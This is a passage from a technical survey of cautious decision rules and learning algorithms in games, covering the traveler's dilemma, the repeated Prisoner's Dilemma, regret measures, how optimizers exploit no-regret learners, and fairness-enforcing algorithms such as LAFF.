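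A designer can also change the update rule. If the agent keeps track of what it would have earned under each distribution had the ball been yellow, "black or yellow" stays at $67 and the agent keeps to its plan. The infra-Bayesian update in Kosoy's learning theory works this way. Hill records a final reply, that any weakness in dynamic settings has to be weighed against how well these rules handle thin evidence, and some theorists think the handling of thin evidence matters more. Whether that holds for a particular agent depends on how often it must act on partial information and whether its designer can make it stick to a plan.

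## What guarantees cost in cooperation: theorems on one-shot and repeated games

How much cooperation an agent gives up for a guarantee depends on the game and on how often the two sides will meet. The simplest case is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
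| Defect | 4 | 1 |

The counterpart faces the same payoffs with the roles reversed. Cooperating always lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the counterpart's by 3, so defection dominates. A maxmin agent defects because 1 is a better worst case than 0. A robust Bayesian defects because defecting is worth 1 more under every distribution in its credal set. A minimax regret agent defects too, since a dominant strategy is the only one that minimizes regret, as *Bridging Utility Maximization and Regret Minimization* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2014) points out. Two such agents get 1 each, when mutual cooperation would have given them 3 each. But an ordinary Bayesian with a single prior would also defect, so caution doesn't cause the loss. The rules start to differ in games where the best action depends on what the counterpart does.

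### The traveler's dilemma

Halpern and Pass analyse a game of this kind in *Iterated Regret Minimization* (2008). An airline damages two travellers' identical luggage and asks each to claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims match, each traveller receives that amount. If they differ, the lower claimant receives the lower claim plus a bonus of 2, and the other receives the lower claim minus 2. For example, travellers who claim 60 and 90 receive 62 and 58 respectively.

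An agent that claims 2 receives at least 2. Any higher claim earns 2 − 2 = 0 if the counterpart claims 2. Randomising can't raise this guarantee, because no strategy earns more than 2 against that counterpart. The maxmin claim is therefore 2. Both travellers claiming 2 is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither can gain by changing its own.

The results for regret are very different. If the counterpart claims m, with m above 2, the best response is m − 1, which pays m + 1. Suppose the agent claims n. If n is higher than m, the agent receives m − 2 and its regret is 3, or 2 if the counterpart claimed the minimum of 2. If n is lower than m, the agent receives n + 2 and its regret is m − n − 1, which reaches 99 − n when the counterpart claims 100. A claim of 2 therefore has a largest regret of 97. The largest regret falls by one with each extra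 dollar claimed until it reaches 3 at a claim of 96, and it stays at 3 for every claim up to 100.

Halpern and Pass break the tie by applying the rule again. If both travellers minimize regret, both claims lie between 96 and 100, and the agent can work out its regret within that range:

| Agent's claim | Counterpart 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
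| 97 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 98 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 99 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Only 97 keeps the largest regret to 2. The argument is odd in that an agent sure of meeting a claim of 97 ought to claim 96. Halpern and Pass reply that the agent gives overwhelming weight to the possibility that it knows nothing about its counterpart. It uses the assumption that the counterpart minimizes regret only to choose among claims that already do well without that assumption.

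Two agents that claim 97 receive 97 each, while two maxmin agents receive 2 each. An agent that claims 97 gives up the guaranteed 2 dollars. A robust Bayesian would usually accept a similar trade. Suppose it gives weight 1 − ε to its best guess, that the counterpart claims 97, and weight ε to the worst payoff each of its own claims could bring. Claiming 96 is then worth 98(1 − ε) and claiming 2 is worth 4 − 2ε, so it claims 96 unless ε exceeds about 98 percent.

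Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005), in *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, asked members of the Game Theory Society to play the game once and to state what they expected others to do. According to Halpern and Pass, 51 members entered, 45 of them with a single claim. Of those 45, 33 claimed at least 95 and only 3 claimed 2. Becker and colleagues report that a fifth of the entrants chose the fully cooperative strategy. Paired against all the entries, 97 did best with an average of 85.09 dollars, and 2 did worst with 3.92. The guarantee held, but a claim of 2 can never earn more than 4 dollars. The success of 97 depended partly on who entered, since it is a good reply to claims of 98 or more but would have earned nothing against maxmin players.

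The regret rule also responds to the size of the bonus. Repeated regret minimization leads to a claim of 61 when the bonus is 20 and a claim of 2 when it is 50 or more, whereas maxmin always leads to 2. Halpern and Pass cite experiments by Capra and colleagues in which claims were high when the bonus was low and fell to the minimum over a few rounds when it was high. A rule that becomes cautious only when misplaced trust would lead to a large loss seems closer than maxmin to what most people would want from a safe agent.

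In some games the security value does not help a player choose a strategy. Suppose two players each demand a whole number of points from 0 to 100, and receive their demands only if these total 100 or less. If the counterpart demands 100, the player gets nothing whatever it demands, so the security value is 0 and every demand is a maxmin strategy. Under the regret rule, a demand of x risks a regret of 100 − x if the counterpart demands 0, and x − 1 if a demand one point lower would have succeeded. The larger of these regrets is smallest when x is 50 or 51, and applying the rule again leaves only 50.

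In the centipede game, two players take turns for up to 100 rounds, and either may stop the game on its turn. In one version, whoever stops at round t receives t, and the other receives t − 2. A maxmin agent that moves first stops at once and takes 1, because a counterpart that stopped at round 2 would leave it with 0. A minimax regret agent waits until round 99 to stop, and its regret never exceeds 1. In the experiments that Halpern and Pass cite, people usually continued for several rounds but rarely to the end.

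### One hundred rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

A similar choice arises in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the players meet for 100 rounds and add up their payoffs. A player using the well-known strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the counterpart's previous move.

| Agent's strategy | Total against a constant defector | Total against tit-for-tat | Guaranteed total |
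|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 100 | 103 | 100 |
| Tit-for-tat | 99 | 300 | 99 |

Always defecting earns at least 1 point a round, which guarantees 100 over 100 rounds. Against tit-for-tat, it earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99. Tit-for-tat guarantees 99, because a counterpart that has exploited it once can't do so again without first cooperating while tit-for-tat defects, which earns the tit-for-tat player 4. Always defecting instead of playing tit-for-tat therefore raises an agent's guarantee by one point but gives up 197 points when the counterpart plays tit-for-tat.

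A robust Bayesian choosing between these two strategies would almost always cooperate. If h is the probability that the counterpart is a constant defector and not a tit-for-tat player, tit-for-tat has the higher expected total when

$$300(1-h) + 99h > 103(1-h) + 100h$$

This holds for every h below 197/198, so the agent plays tit-for-tat unless its credal set includes a probability of hostility above about 99.5 percent. Minimax regret also favours tit-for-tat. The most anyone can earn against tit-for-tat is 301, by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last. Against these two counterparts, tit-for-tat has a largest regret of 1, compared with 198 for always defecting.

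An agent can also guarantee 100 by defecting in the first round and afterwards cooperating only when it is at least one point ahead of its guarantee, so that it never risks more than it has gained. Against tit-for-tat, this agent earns 4, then 0, then 3 in each of the remaining 98 rounds, for a total of 298. A strict guarantee can therefore sacrifice little if the counterpart is willing to cooperate first. But two strict maxmin agents never start cooperating, and both end with exactly 100. Each must keep defecting as long as the other has only defected, because a single unreturned act of cooperation would leave it below 100. For cooperation to start, one of them has to accept some risk of falling below 100, and allowing a shortfall of one point over the 100 rounds is enough.

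Tit-for-tat guarantees an average of 0.99 per round, compared with a security value of 1. Over 10,000 rounds, it guarantees an average of 0.9999. If the designer requires only a floor on the long-run average, the agent gives up almost no cooperation here.

That result depends on how much an agent can lose from a single betrayal. Suppose a cheated cooperator lost 1,000 points instead of earning 0. An agent that cooperated until the first betrayal and defected ever after could finish 100 rounds with a total of −901 points. It would need about 100,000 rounds to bring its average within 0.01 of the security value, and a real agent might not survive the first loss.

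### External regret and policy regret

Researchers who study learning agents often ask for more than a floor. The usual target is low external regret, which compares the agent's total over T rounds with what the best single action would have earned against the moves the counterpart actually made:

$$\max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a, b_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b_t)$$

Here a_t and b_t are the moves of the agent and the counterpart in round t. An algorithm has no regret in this sense if, whatever the counterpart does, the gap divided by T shrinks to zero or below as T grows. Such an algorithm also secures the long-run floor, because the best action against any record of the counterpart's moves earns at least the security value on average.

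In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, this stronger guarantee rules out cooperation. Whatever the counterpart plays, the agent scores 1 point less by cooperating than by defecting, so its external regret equals the number of rounds in which it cooperated. Two tit-for-tat players score 300 each over 100 rounds, and each has an external regret of 100. That regret is the gap between 300 and the 400 points a constant defector would score if the counterpart kept cooperating, which a tit-for-tat player would not do. To keep external regret low, the agent has to defect nearly all the time, and against tit-for-tat its average payoff then falls towards 1.

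Holding the counterpart's moves fixed makes sense when the agent is one of thousands of traders in a market, but not when it faces a single counterpart that reacts. Policy regret counts those reactions:

$$\max_{\pi'} U_T(\pi', \varphi) - U_T(\pi, \varphi)$$

U_T(π, φ) is the agent's total payoff when it follows policy π and the counterpart responds according to φ. Against tit-for-tat, always defecting has a policy regret of 198 and playing tit-for-tat has a policy regret of 1, so cooperation now does better by this measure. But policy regret is much harder to work with than external regret, which an agent can calculate from the record of play, because it depends on reactions the agent never saw.

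*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to make the problem manageable. Some researchers assumed that each round's outcome depends only on the last few actions. This is too narrow for repeated games, because an early move can start a chain of reactions that affects play long after both sides have forgotten the move. Others compared the agent only with fixed actions and assumed that the counterpart largely ignores recent play.

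Liu and colleagues define a broader measure, repeated policy regret, in which the comparison strategy and the counterpart's strategy can both respond to past play and change over time. Two tit-for-tat players have low regret by this measure. Without restrictions, the regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds whatever the agent does. Guaranteeing low regret requires limits on how much the comparison strategy changes and on how many past rounds it and the counterpart's strategy can depend on.

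Even then, the optimisation problem is non-convex, so an algorithm that improves its answer in small steps can get stuck far from the best one. Liu and colleagues offer three algorithms. The first assumes a subroutine that can solve this hard problem, the second minimises a linear approximation, and the third works directly if counterparts change their strategies slowly. When all players minimise regret in this way, they can learn certain equilibria of the repeated game. In experiments on games such as the stag hunt, where cooperation pays best but only if both sides cooperate, players reached more cooperative outcomes.

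### Requirements for a learning agent

Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, set regret aside and listed the average payoffs that a good learner should reach:

- Targeted optimality: against any counterpart in a class that the designer chooses, the agent earns at least what a best response would earn.
- Compatibility: against a copy of itself, it earns at least its lowest payoff in any Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other.
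- Safety: against anyone at all, it earns at least the security value.

The agent may fall short of each target by a small ε, and it must reach them with high probability within a number of rounds that grows only polynomially as the requirements tighten.

Their algorithm meets all of these requirements when the target class consists of stationary counterparts, which draw every move from the same distribution. It starts by "bullying", which means committing to the strategy that gives it the highest payoff if the counterpart plays a best response. If the counterpart's moves look stationary, the agent switches to a best response. Otherwise, it keeps bullying if that has earned high payoffs, and responds to the counterpart's recent moves if not. Whenever its average payoff drops too far below the security value, it plays the maxmin strategy for a while.

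Powers and Shoham tested the algorithm against six other learning algorithms and four fixed strategies, on a large collection of games called GAMUT. Each match lasted 200,000 rounds, and only the last 20,000 counted. The algorithm earned more than any rival against every opponent except itself. A pure bully earned more against the algorithm than the algorithm earned against its own copy, because the algorithm always yields to a bully in games such as Chicken. When each method played a copy of itself, the algorithm came a close second to Hyper-Q. These are good results, but scoring only the last tenth of each match leaves out payoffs lost while learning, and none of the opponents had been built to defeat this algorithm.

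An agent can also satisfy all three requirements by always defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though they appear to require some cooperation. Defection is the best response to every stationary counterpart, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, and defecting guarantees at least the floor payoff.

Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, closed this gap in two ways. They required copies of the agent to reach a Pareto efficient outcome, where no player can do better without another doing worse, which rules out mutual defection. They also widened the target class to counterparts that respond to the last k rounds, including tit-for-tat. But the agent then needs a trial period that grows exponentially with k, because a counterpart might be generous after only one of the many possible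 sequences of k rounds.

In two-player matches between copies, with payoffs between −1 and 1, the basic version of the new agent averaged 0.496. Most of the other learners averaged 0.37 to 0.40, and maxmin agents averaged 0.103. The comparison somewhat favours the new agent, because it had a built-in signal for recognising its copies, which was to play one action for a set number of rounds and then another. Still, the gap between 0.496 and 0.103 gives a fair idea of how much strict maxmin agents lose when they play each other across a wide range of games.

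Efficient outcomes can be very unequal, so a designer may also want copies to share the gains. In *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games*, Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2019) have both players aim for equal gains above their security values. In one of their examples, each player's security value is 0.3. Maximizing the total payoff would leave one player with 0.1, but alternating between two unequal outcomes gives each just over 0.92.

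The players start without knowing the payoffs, and after T rounds they fall short of this target by an amount of order T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. No algorithm can do much better. A single learner with no counterpart can typically keep the shortfall to order √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall is 10,000 points for the players and 1,000 for the single learner.

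All of these agents need to see the counterpart's moves. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, designed one that looks only at its own rewards. It cooperates while its average reward stays above a threshold, and otherwise switches to a selfish policy. The threshold lies between what the agent earns when both sides cooperate and what it earns when it cooperates and the counterpart defects:

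$$\text{threshold} = (1-\alpha)\,\rho_{CC} + \alpha\,\rho_{CD}$$

A higher α makes the agent more lenient. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the threshold is 3(1 − α). If α is 0.5, the agent stops cooperating once its average falls to 1.5, well above the security value of 1. If α is 0.9, the threshold is 0.3, and a counterpart can hold the agent's average there by defecting whenever the agent cooperates. The agent is therefore guaranteed its security value only if α is at most 2/3.

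Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in the long run this agent cooperates fully with cooperators, and that a counterpart that pushes it below the threshold earns no more than mutual defection would give. They acknowledge that the agent has no general guarantee against an adversary willing to destroy value. It can also be slow to notice cheating. In a version of Pong where selfish play did rare but heavy damage to the other side, defectors exploited the agent in short games because the damage often came too late to trigger a response.

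### What no learner can guarantee

Targeted optimality covers only a chosen class of counterparts, and some classes are too broad for any agent to play optimally against every member. One such class contains a counterpart that always cooperates and another that plays grim trigger, cooperating until the agent first defects and then defecting forever. The best reply to the first is to defect in all 100 rounds, for 400 points. The best reply to grim trigger is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, for 301. The agent can tell them apart only by defecting, and if it does so before the last round, it can no longer earn 301 points against grim trigger.

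If the agent first defects in round t and continues to defect, it earns 401 − t from the unconditional cooperator and 101 + 2t from grim trigger. Its policy regret is t − 1 against the cooperator and 200 − 2t against grim trigger. Both equal 66 at t = 67, and randomising over t can't bring the larger of the two below that. In longer games, the smallest achievable regret stays at about two-thirds of a point per round.

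Caution favours cooperation in this example, because defecting is the dangerous move. An agent that cooperates until the last round earns 301 against either counterpart. A robust Bayesian prefers this to defecting from the start if it thinks the probability of grim trigger could be above one-third.

Powers and colleagues make the same point by pairing grim trigger with the opposite strategy, which cooperates until the agent first cooperates. They judge the agent only against what it can still achieve after an initial trial period, so irreversible mistakes made while exploring don't count against it. An agent can meet this requirement, but it still bears the losses from those mistakes.

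A designer might hope to do better against counterparts that forgive. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that forgiveness isn't enough. They call a partner open-ended if the long-run average from settling on any given action is the same whatever happened earlier, so no mistake does permanent damage. In their game, two players each choose one of N options and earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For any learning algorithm, they construct an open-ended partner that holds its long-run average below that of the best fixed action by an amount that is at least, or as close as one likes to,

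$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N-2}{N}\right)^2$$

With ten options this is 0.32, and it approaches 1/2 as N grows.

The proof chooses the partner's strategy according to how the learner explores. If the learner eventually settles on one option, the partner plays at random until the learner has almost certainly settled, and from then on rewards only the option that the learner was least likely to pick. If the learner never stops exploring, then each time it tries an option, the partner plays at random for slightly longer than the learner is likely to stay, and would match it consistently only after that. Every option then seems to pay about 1/N, which the learner could have guaranteed by choosing at random, although any of them would have paid 1 to a learner that stuck with it.

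Earlier positive results assumed that some fixed trial period is long enough to judge an action. Loftin and Oliehoek show that even a simple learning rule can violate this assumption. A partner using fictitious play, for example, chooses the best response to the agent's average past behaviour. After the agent has chosen one option n times, the partner may need to see another option more than n times before it switches, so the trial period needed keeps getting longer.

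The theorem's proof relies on a partner who knows the agent's algorithm in detail and plans around it, and few real partners would go to that trouble to avoid cooperating. If the algorithm might not settle down, the partner's strategy may even be one that no computer could carry out. No one yet knows whether some computable learner can succeed with every computable open-ended partner. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners adapt only when adapting serves their own goals. Even without that assumption, the agent can still guarantee its security value without learning.

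### Whether early risks become negligible

In the 100-round example, a small initial risk seemed clearly worth taking, but an agent with few interactions ahead of it has less time to recover. Li and Lukyanov (2025), in *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, study players who interact only twice, once when young with an old partner and once when old with a young one. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. A player who cheats a cooperator gets b, which is more than 1, and the cheated cooperator loses a private amount ℓ between 0 and 1. A young player who cheats a cooperator carries a mark that the next partner can see. Honest players cooperate with unmarked partners, while the others are strategic and always defect when old.

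Suppose b is 1.5 and 60 percent of players are honest. If strategic players maximize expected payoff, then in the only equilibrium every young strategic player cooperates with unmarked partners to reach old age with a clean record. Under the worst-case rule that Li and Lukyanov consider, none of them cooperates.

The rule evaluates each action against the worst possible current partner and holds the chance of future cooperation fixed. For both actions, the worst partner is a strategic old player, who defects. Defecting against a defector does not count against the young player, so its reputation is safe either way and cooperating only lowers its payoff by ℓ. The rule leaves out the benefit of a good reputation, because that benefit depends on meeting an honest partner.

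Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021) are much more hopeful in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, arguing that the payoff lost to early caution becomes a negligible fraction of the total over a long game. Their agent treats its safety margin as capital. It cooperates only as often as that capital can cover the possible losses, and it adds any payoff above the security value to the amount it may risk later.

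In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose the agent may risk 0.01 points in total. Its counterpart defects in the first round and afterwards cooperates with the same probability that the agent did in the previous round. The agent cooperates with probability 0.01 in round 1. In round 2 it defects and gains 0.03 points on average from the counterpart's response, and it risks this gain in round 3. The amount it risks triples every two rounds, and from round 11 it has gained enough to cooperate every time. It finishes about 18 points behind an agent that cooperated from the start, whether the game lasts 100 rounds or 10,000.

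This calculation assumes, as Roman and colleagues also do, that the counterpart responds to the agent's intended probability of cooperating. That assumption is generous, because a counterpart that sees only the agent's actual moves would usually see nothing but defection for many rounds.

Their simulations show a smaller benefit. They trained agents on the same game with every payoff divided by four, so the totals given here are multiplied by four. Two agents that began with no capital earned about 136 each over 100 rounds, compared with 100 for mutual defection and 300 for full cooperation. More starting capital raised this to about 181, while an agent's total against a constant defector fell only from 99.3 to 98.6. The extra risk was therefore well worth taking, but 100 rounds were not enough for the agents to get close to full cooperation.

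The two papers are consistent. Early risks become negligible when the same agent has many rounds ahead of it and no single loss is large. Li and Lukyanov's young player has one interaction left and no safety margin, so it cannot spread the loss. Cooperating lowers its worst-case payoff by exactly ℓ, so a modest margin of 0.2 would allow players with ℓ below 0.2 to cooperate. In their model, these are a fifth of the strategic young players.

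Even in a long game, a guaranteed minimum payoff doesn't ensure a fair share of the gains. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that a selfish counterpart could push their agent into accepting less, as long as the agent still receives more than its security value.

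## Counterparts who know the agent's rule

A counterpart that knows how an agent decides can often take most of the gains from an interaction without ever breaking the agent's guarantee. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, illustrate this with Chicken, a game in which each player either yields or pushes. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell:

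| | Counterpart yields | Counterpart pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| Agent pushes | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

Yielding guarantees the agent 0.25, which is its security value. If the counterpart commits to pushing in every round, the agent's best response is to yield, so it earns 0.25 a round and its guarantee holds. Its external regret is zero, because pushing would have earned it nothing. Its policy regret is also zero, because this counterpart would not have reacted to anything the agent did. Yet if the players had taken turns pushing, they would have averaged 0.625 each.

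An agent is exploitable if its rule lets a counterpart gain at its expense by adopting an unfair strategy. In Chicken, a maxmin agent always yields, so a counterpart that knows this can earn 1 a round by pushing. An agent that applies minimax regret separately in each round pushes with probability 2/3. Its counterpart then averages 1/3 whatever it does, so it gains no advantage by pushing. If it pushes anyway, though, the agent averages only 0.083. A robust Bayesian pushes as long as its credal set puts the chance of meeting a push below 2/3. If it learns from the record of play, it will eventually learn to yield to a counterpart that keeps pushing.

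### What an informed counterpart can secure

Researchers usually call the informed counterpart an optimizer and the agent a learner. The optimizer knows the learner's algorithm and plans a sequence of moves against it. Its benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the highest average payoff it could get by publicly committing to one mixed strategy if the learner best responds. In Chicken this is 1, because the optimizer can commit to pushing.

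Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that an optimizer can get as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value against any learner with no external regret, if none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. The optimizer plays its Stackelberg strategy, slightly adjusted so that the reply it wants is the learner's only best response. Any other reply adds a fixed amount to the learner's regret, so a no-regret learner can choose other replies in only a vanishing fraction of rounds.

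A no-regret agent can't avoid exploitation in Chicken without giving up its guarantee. The optimizer averages 1 only if the learner yields while the optimizer pushes, and that outcome gives the learner 0.25. Every no-regret agent therefore ends up with its security value against a counterpart committed to pushing.

### Mean-based learners and swap regret

Some learners let the optimizer earn even more than the Stackelberg value. A mean-based learner rarely plays an action whose total payoff so far is well behind another's. Multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret algorithm that favours actions exponentially according to their past totals, works this way. Deng and colleagues construct a game that shows the danger. Here the optimizer's payoff comes first, and 0.01 stands for any small positive number:

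| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer's Stackelberg value is 0. The optimizer earns a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid.

Suppose instead that the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500, against a learner that always picks the action with the best total so far. During the first half, the learner plays Left while Mid's total falls to −500. When the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left loses its small lead within a few rounds and the learner moves to Right. Mid is now the best reply, but its total takes the whole second half to return to zero. The optimizer earns about 990 points in all. In long games, a learner using multiplicative weights is nearly as easy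 to steer.

The learner's external regret is about zero, because no single action would have earned more than 0 over the whole game. Its mistake appears only in the rounds when it played Right, where Mid would have earned about 495 points more. Swap regret detects this by allowing a different replacement for each action:

$$\max_{\phi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u(\phi(a_t), b_t) - u(a_t, b_t)\big]$$

The function φ assigns a replacement to every action, such as "whenever you played Right, play Mid instead". A learner has no swap regret if, against every counterpart, this total divided by T falls to zero or below as T grows.

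Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer facing a no-swap-regret learner can't average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. They group the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, that action must be close to a best response to the optimizer's average play, because otherwise the learner would have gained by swapping it for another. Each group therefore resembles a commitment by the optimizer followed by a best response, which can't give the optimizer more than its Stackelberg value. The same limit holds against any no-regret learner if the learner has only two actions or the game is constant-sum.

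Guarantees stronger than low external regret but weaker than low swap regret do not always hold an optimizer to its Stackelberg value. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any algorithm without low swap regret, there is a game in which an optimizer gains a fixed amount per round above that value. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) describes a learner that has low external regret on every stretch of the game, but against which an optimizer in one three-by-three game still earns 1/2 a round instead of 1/3.

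Low swap regret makes a learner non-manipulable, meaning that the optimizer gains nothing by varying its play over time. Such a learner can still be exploitable, because the committed pusher in Chicken never varies its play and its Stackelberg value is already the highest payoff in the table.

Even this protection is harder to achieve in more complicated settings. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, consider several sellers whose pricing algorithms face the owner of a marketplace. The owner may be able to manipulate the sellers as a group even if each has low swap regret. The sellers can prevent this by running coordinated algorithms that compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and Collina and colleagues prove that, in general, preventing it requires a computation at least as hard. Budgets create another problem,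 since a learner must decide whether to spend now or save for later and can no longer guarantee low regret against every sequence of moves. Fikioris and colleagues nevertheless construct an efficient non-manipulable learner for games with budgets.

### Choosing an algorithm for unknown counterparts

A learner usually doesn't know what its counterpart wants, so it can't choose the algorithm that works best against that counterpart. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, ask which algorithms it can still rule out. One algorithm dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much against every possible counterpart, and clearly more against at least one, ignoring differences whose per-round average shrinks to zero. An algorithm that no other dominates is Pareto-optimal.

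Learning algorithms can be compared by their menus. An algorithm's menu is the set of long-run patterns of joint play that an optimizer can bring about against it, and the optimizer picks the pattern it prefers. All algorithms with no swap regret have the same menu, and every no-regret algorithm's menu contains it. In Chicken, that shared menu includes the pattern in which the optimizer always pushes and the learner always yields.

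Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that every algorithm with no swap regret is Pareto-optimal, and that multiplicative weights is dominated in some games. This is a good reason to avoid multiplicative weights against a strategic counterpart, but it doesn't establish one best replacement. Infinitely many other algorithms are also Pareto-optimal, and some manipulable ones do better against particular counterparts. In certain contracting problems, for example, a manipulable learner leaves both sides better off. In some auctions, though, a seller can manipulate a mean-based bidder and leave it with nothing.

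If the agent has some idea of what counterparts want, it can plan for their self-interest. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025) give the learner a list of possible payoff functions for its counterpart, the optimizer, with a probability for each. The learner commits to an algorithm, and the optimizer, which knows its own payoffs, responds as well as it can. The paper shows how to find the learner's best no-regret algorithm in polynomial time. This algorithm effectively offers each type of optimizer a pattern of play, and switches to an algorithm with no swap regret if the optimizer deviates.

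Without the no-regret condition, the best algorithm seems much harder to find, but the same paper gives an efficient learner for one worst-case version of the problem. This learner approaches the highest payoff it can secure against every type on the list. This guarantee can be much higher than the security value because it leaves out counterparts that would hurt themselves just to hurt the agent. In Chicken, an agent that is sure its counterpart has the payoffs in the table can commit to pushing and expect to earn 1. The agent then becomes the exploiter, and if its counterpart has made the same commitment, both get nothing.

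### Secrecy, noise and computation

An optimizer needs information to exploit a learner, so a designer might try to withhold it. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, study an optimizer that doesn't know the learner's payoffs. They construct two games that it can't tell apart. Whatever algorithm it uses, some no-regret learner keeps the optimizer a fixed amount per round below its Stackelberg value in one of the games. But if the optimizer knows enough about how the learner updates its strategy, it can sometimes work out the learner's payoffs in a short trial period and then exploit the learner. In Chicken, it only needs to know that the agent prefers 0.25 to 0.

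Random errors in the learner's records offer little protection either, at least in zero-sum games. In these games, a no-regret guarantee already limits the optimizer's average gain per round to an amount that shrinks towards zero, and *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) gives strategies that capture nearly all of what remains. In *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) give the example of a goalkeeper who leans towards whichever side past kicks have made more rewarding to cover. A kicker who anticipates these adjustments can gain from them, while one who aims left or right with equal probability gains nothing extra. They prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed strategy gains at most a constant amount when records are noisy, while an active one can still gain an amount of order √T over T rounds. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 points over a million rounds, or 0.001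 a round.

The best exploitation can also be very hard to compute. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time optimizer can always get within a certain fixed amount per round of the best possible payoff against multiplicative weights. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. The proof encodes a version of the travelling salesman problem in the game, so that a near-optimal sequence of moves would also give a near-optimal tour.

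Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extend this result to a broad class of mean-based learners and show that randomising doesn't make the optimizer's task easier. They start from the problem of choosing as many points of a network as possible without choosing two that are directly connected. In their game, the optimizer spends some rounds "activating" a point and later collects a reward for it, but activating two connected points limits that reward. Zero-sum games are much easier, because the optimizer does close to optimally by best-responding to the learner's current strategy in each round. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes some mean-based learners against which an optimizer needs exponentially many rounds even to approximate its Stackelberg value.

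A designer shouldn't rely on the hardness theorems for safety, because they concern the best exploitation in specially constructed games, and a counterpart can do a lot of damage with a far simpler strategy. In the three-action game above, the optimizer switched moves once, and in Chicken it never had to switch.

### From S++ to LAFF

To discourage a committed pusher, an agent must sometimes refuse to give its best response. S++, an algorithm from Crandall's *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (2014), is an otherwise capable agent that won't do this. It chooses among ready-made strategies, called experts, each with a "potential", which is roughly the payoff the expert should earn if things go well. S++ keeps an aspiration level that starts at the highest potential and moves towards the payoffs it receives, and it considers only experts whose potential meets this level. With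 payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, S++ plays the maxmin strategy if its total falls more than 100 points below what it would have earned by receiving its security value every round.

These features help S++ learn quickly and protect its guaranteed minimum payoff, but they also reward bullying. When the counterpart refuses every ambitious proposal, S++ lowers its aspiration level until the payoff from giving in is acceptable.

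DiGiovanni and Tewari designed LAFF, short for Lead and Follow Fairly, to adapt to different counterparts without rewarding bullies. It knows both players' payoffs, and both players can see a public random signal, which lets them take turns by tossing a coin. LAFF prepares for three classes of counterpart:

- Bounded-memory counterparts follow a fixed rule that depends on the last K rounds.
- Followers learn a best response once the agent settles into a stable pattern, provided that the response pays them at least what they consider fair.
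- Adversarial counterparts may do anything.

LAFF's standard of fairness is the egalitarian solution that Tossou and colleagues also used, based on each player's gain over its security value. In Chicken the players reach it by taking turns, for 0.625 each. LAFF also requires the solution to be enforceable, which means that the counterpart must lose by breaking the agreement:

$$K u_2 \ge K v_2 + r + \varepsilon$$

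Here u₂ is the counterpart's average payoff under the agreement, v₂ is its security value, r is the most it can gain by deviating once, and ε is a small margin. If the counterpart deviates, the agent punishes it by holding it to its security value for up to K rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, u₂ is 3, v₂ is 1 and r is 1, so one round of punishment is enough. In Chicken, a counterpart always loses by deviating from its turn, so the agent only has to keep taking its own turns.

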